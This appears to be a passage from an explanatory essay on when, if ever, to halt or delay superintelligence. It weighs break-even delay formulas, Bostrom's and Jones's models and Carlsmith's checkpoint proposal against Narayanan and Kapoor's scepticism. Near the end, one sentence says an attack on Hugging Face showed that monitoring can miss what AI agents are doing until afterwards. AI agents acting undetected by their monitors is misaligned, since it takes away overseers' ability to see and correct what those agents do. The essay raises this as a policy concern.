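Waiting is easier to justify when the machine is more dangerous. If the chance of disaster is 50%, a year's delay needs to cut it by only 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, because the people who die during that year would have had only a 50% chance of surviving without the delay.

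In this example, a delay that brings no safety progress always loses lives on average. Each year, 60 million people would die, and launching at once would have saved an average of 48 million of them. A ten-year delay saves lives overall only if it brings the risk below 13.7%. A thirty-year delay would lose lives even if it made the machine perfectly safe, because more than a fifth of the people now alive would have died. In reality, the longest worthwhile delay is shorter than thirty years, since people die at a higher rate as they age.

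### Counting future generations

The answer changes a great deal if people who don't exist yet also count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposed that each of the roughly ten trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that this favours caution over speed, though it sounds like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For example, one per cent of a billion-year future is ten million years.

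The conclusion depends on adding up the value of all future lives without counting distant ones for less. It also assumes that the delay does no other harm. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year as the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting ten million.

Bostrom's argument therefore supports a halt that makes superintelligence safer, but not a permanent one. A permanent ban might count as an existential catastrophe by his definition, which includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential.

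If the 0.1% rate replaces the 0.75% death rate in the example, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.08 percentage points. Even on this view, delay without safety progress is a loss, because it adds background risk and brings no benefit.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves out future generations. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it increases life expectancy as long as the chance of universal death is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 more years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than 40.

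The 97% threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. The calculation also assumes that living 35 times as long is 35 times as valuable, but few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Later versions of Bostrom's model account for this caution, which somewhat lengthens the best delay.

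The more useful version asks when to launch. Let p be the chance of disaster today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The best delay in years is:

t = ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] / r

If the formula gives zero or less, people should launch at once. With Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, it gives the following delays:

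| Chance of disaster today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

If safety improves quickly, the machine is soon safe enough that there is little reason to keep waiting. Waiting also makes little sense if safety improves very slowly, because the danger falls too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime, unless the danger is extreme. The longest delays are justified when safety improves at a moderate rate or when disaster is nearly certain.

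The old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch of superintelligence than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time left to wait. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore shortens the best delay before launch.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. His description is partly fair. Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards human-level AI, but also being ready to pause before deploying it fully. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he would not endorse its viewpoint all things considered, and that he sees it as one part of a more plausible view.

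Someone who accepts the viewpoint can still dispute the death rate. Bostrom derives his rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, from average remaining life expectancy, and it is more than three times the share of people who die each year. Carlsmith thinks it is too high. For a delay of a few years, the share who die each year seems the better figure, because most people now alive are not close to death.

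The next table shows how much this matters. The chance of disaster starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, so it is 19% after one year. As in the break-even example, success ends the danger completely.

| Who counts, and the yearly loss while waiting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 2.5% die | none | 20% |
| People now alive, 0.75% die | 9 years | 13% |
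| All generations, 0.1% chance of extinction | 46 years | 2% |

The last row also shows why counting future generations does not require waiting for certainty that AI is safe. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. A halt that lasts until safety is proven may expose people to larger risks from other causes.

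### How much wealth is worth the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs the danger of AI against economic growth. He supposes that AI makes people 10% richer each year but carries a 1% annual chance of ending humanity. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. The expected loss of life from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain.

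Using AI is worthwhile at first, but life becomes more valuable as people get richer. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone who already has plenty:

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
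|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost rises to 12%, and people should stop at once in all three cases. The table shows that reasonable people who agree about the danger can still disagree about a halt because they value money differently. It is not a forecast, since Jones calls both rates "completely made up".

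At a risk aversion of 2, welfare has an upper limit. With Jones's figures, unlimited wealth would raise a person's welfare from 6 to only 7, so it could never justify more than a 14% risk of death. But extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Jones found that if AI greatly reduces mortality, people may rationally accept large risks of extinction, a conclusion that agrees with Bostrom's. So the promise of cures is a much stronger argument against a halt than the promise of growth.

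Coding errors can also change these models' results. Houlden extended the model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* to include safety progress, then reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had affected the results for the best length of a pause. With the corrected code, a pause was optimal in some cases where it had not been before.

Safety progress also depends on spending, and money spent well could make a short delay achieve as much as a long one. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American. In most of the cases he considered, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk, even if future generations are given no weight.

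### Halting first and building later

Halting and building can also be stages of one plan. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and MIRI's draft agreement would both let development resume once it was safe enough. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes when such a plan would help.

He thinks a perfectly coordinated world would delay superintelligence by at least several years. To be worthwhile, a delay would need to reduce the risk by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be quite easy at first because nobody has yet done the easiest safety research, but he is less confident that progress would continue at that rate for decades.

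In the real world, he worries most about how a halt could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve a product without making it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Internationally, nobody is neutral enough to do this easily. An American company might have to show that its next system was safe by revealing its algorithms to inspectors, some of whom might be working for China. Any leak would help secret projects catch up and so shorten the halt. Governments could avoid this by sharing everything in a single project or by letting one country enforce the rules, but either would put enormous power in a few hands. A democracy might also give up its lead to an authoritarian rival.

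A company can avoid most of these dangers by using up its own lead. If it is six months ahead of its competitors, it can spend six months on safety without falling behind. Bostrom also finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But for the same reason it can't last long.

Carlsmith prefers a series of checkpoints to one long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of ability, and regulators could adjust the standard if secret projects were catching up. The delay only works if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to increase human intelligence until people were clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing that to take more than a decade, longer than a halt is likely to last. He therefore wants a halt to allow alignment research on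 real systems, much of it done by AI, and thinks it would be a mistake to abandon that research and work only for a ban.

People who accept both stages still disagree about when to stop. Bostrom would wait until human-level AI exists and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers could then test the actual system and make their fastest progress. The campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. Waiting gives researchers more to learn from, but it is riskier if AI has begun to improve itself quickly, because the best moment to stop might last only weeks. An early stop is easier to enforce, but people may lose patience before the most important research is possible. Governments could reduce this conflict by preparing inspections now and deciding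 later when to use them.

### Rejecting the choice

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the choice between a friendly superintelligence and a halt. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world because factories had to reorganise before they could benefit from it. They expect businesses and governments to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. People could keep control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

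They also distrust calculations like the ones above, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They would choose policies that help whatever happens, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. They oppose restricting AI to a few developers, because this concentrates power and lets a single failure do more damage.

They are probably right that hospitals and banks will adopt AI slowly. That is less reassuring about AI companies, which already use their own models for research and don't have to wait for others to adopt AI. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that monitoring can fail to detect what agents are doing until afterwards.

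Their scepticism about the probabilities is a good reason not to treat any of the delays in the tables as advice. It doesn't settle what to do, because going ahead also means taking a risk of unknown probability. The defences they recommend would help with either course. They would limit the damage from a badly built machine and lower the other risks people face during a halt.
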